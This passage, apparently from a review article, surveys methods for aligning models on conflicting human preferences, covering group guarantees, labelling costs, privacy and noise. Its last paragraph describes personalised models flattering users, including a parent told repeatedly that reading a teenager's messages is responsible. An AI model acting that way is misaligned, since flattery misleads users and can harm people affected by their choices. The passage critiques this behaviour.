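Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for training on conflicting feedback that needs only one comparison per person and allows people to belong to several groups. It aims to do nearly as well for each group as the best fixed mix of answers for that group. The researchers tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix was 1.08 times as good as the method's results, compared with 1.28 times for a method that ignored groups.

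Smaller groups still require more data. Guaranteeing the same limit on error takes 20 times as many users in total for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 20%. The guarantee also weakens when people choose more consistently, because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

### What it costs to keep disagreement

At 50 cents a label, a developer with $5,000 can label either 10,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs ten times. Linking each annotator's labels is much cheaper, but it puts annotators' privacy at risk. Methods that give different answers to different groups also put users' privacy at risk, because they require knowing or inferring each user's group. Brodkey and colleagues suggest using account settings and stored memories, which may contain sensitive information.

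All of these methods can also count noise as opinion. If 20% of the labels are careless, a vote share counts them the same way as labels from a sincere minority, and the non-attitudes described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* become part of the training target. Forced choices can make indifference look like lasting disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when comparison data can separate the two.

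A model that learns how uncertain people are can also pick up unrelated patterns. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) estimate an uncertainty level for each prompt, but show that differences in answer length alone can change the estimate.

The worst-off rule may give noise more influence. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their version of the objective, the worst-served group is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible answers. People who click at random would look much like that group, so training could concentrate on satisfying them. The conduct checks therefore matter more when a developer plans to protect small groups than when it plans to average everyone's preferences.

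Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models can create echo chambers, and they deliberately use a small set of reward models instead of one per user. Personalised models may also flatter people, as ChatGPT did after the April 2025 update. When a model is trained on one person's approval, no other users' feedback offsets that person's wish to be told they are right. A parent who already wants to read their teenager's messages might be told every time that this is the responsible choice. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single shared model may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual preference. A developer could follow that advice by letting the model adapt to how much a parent values privacy, while giving every parent the same account of whether reading messages makes teenagers safer.
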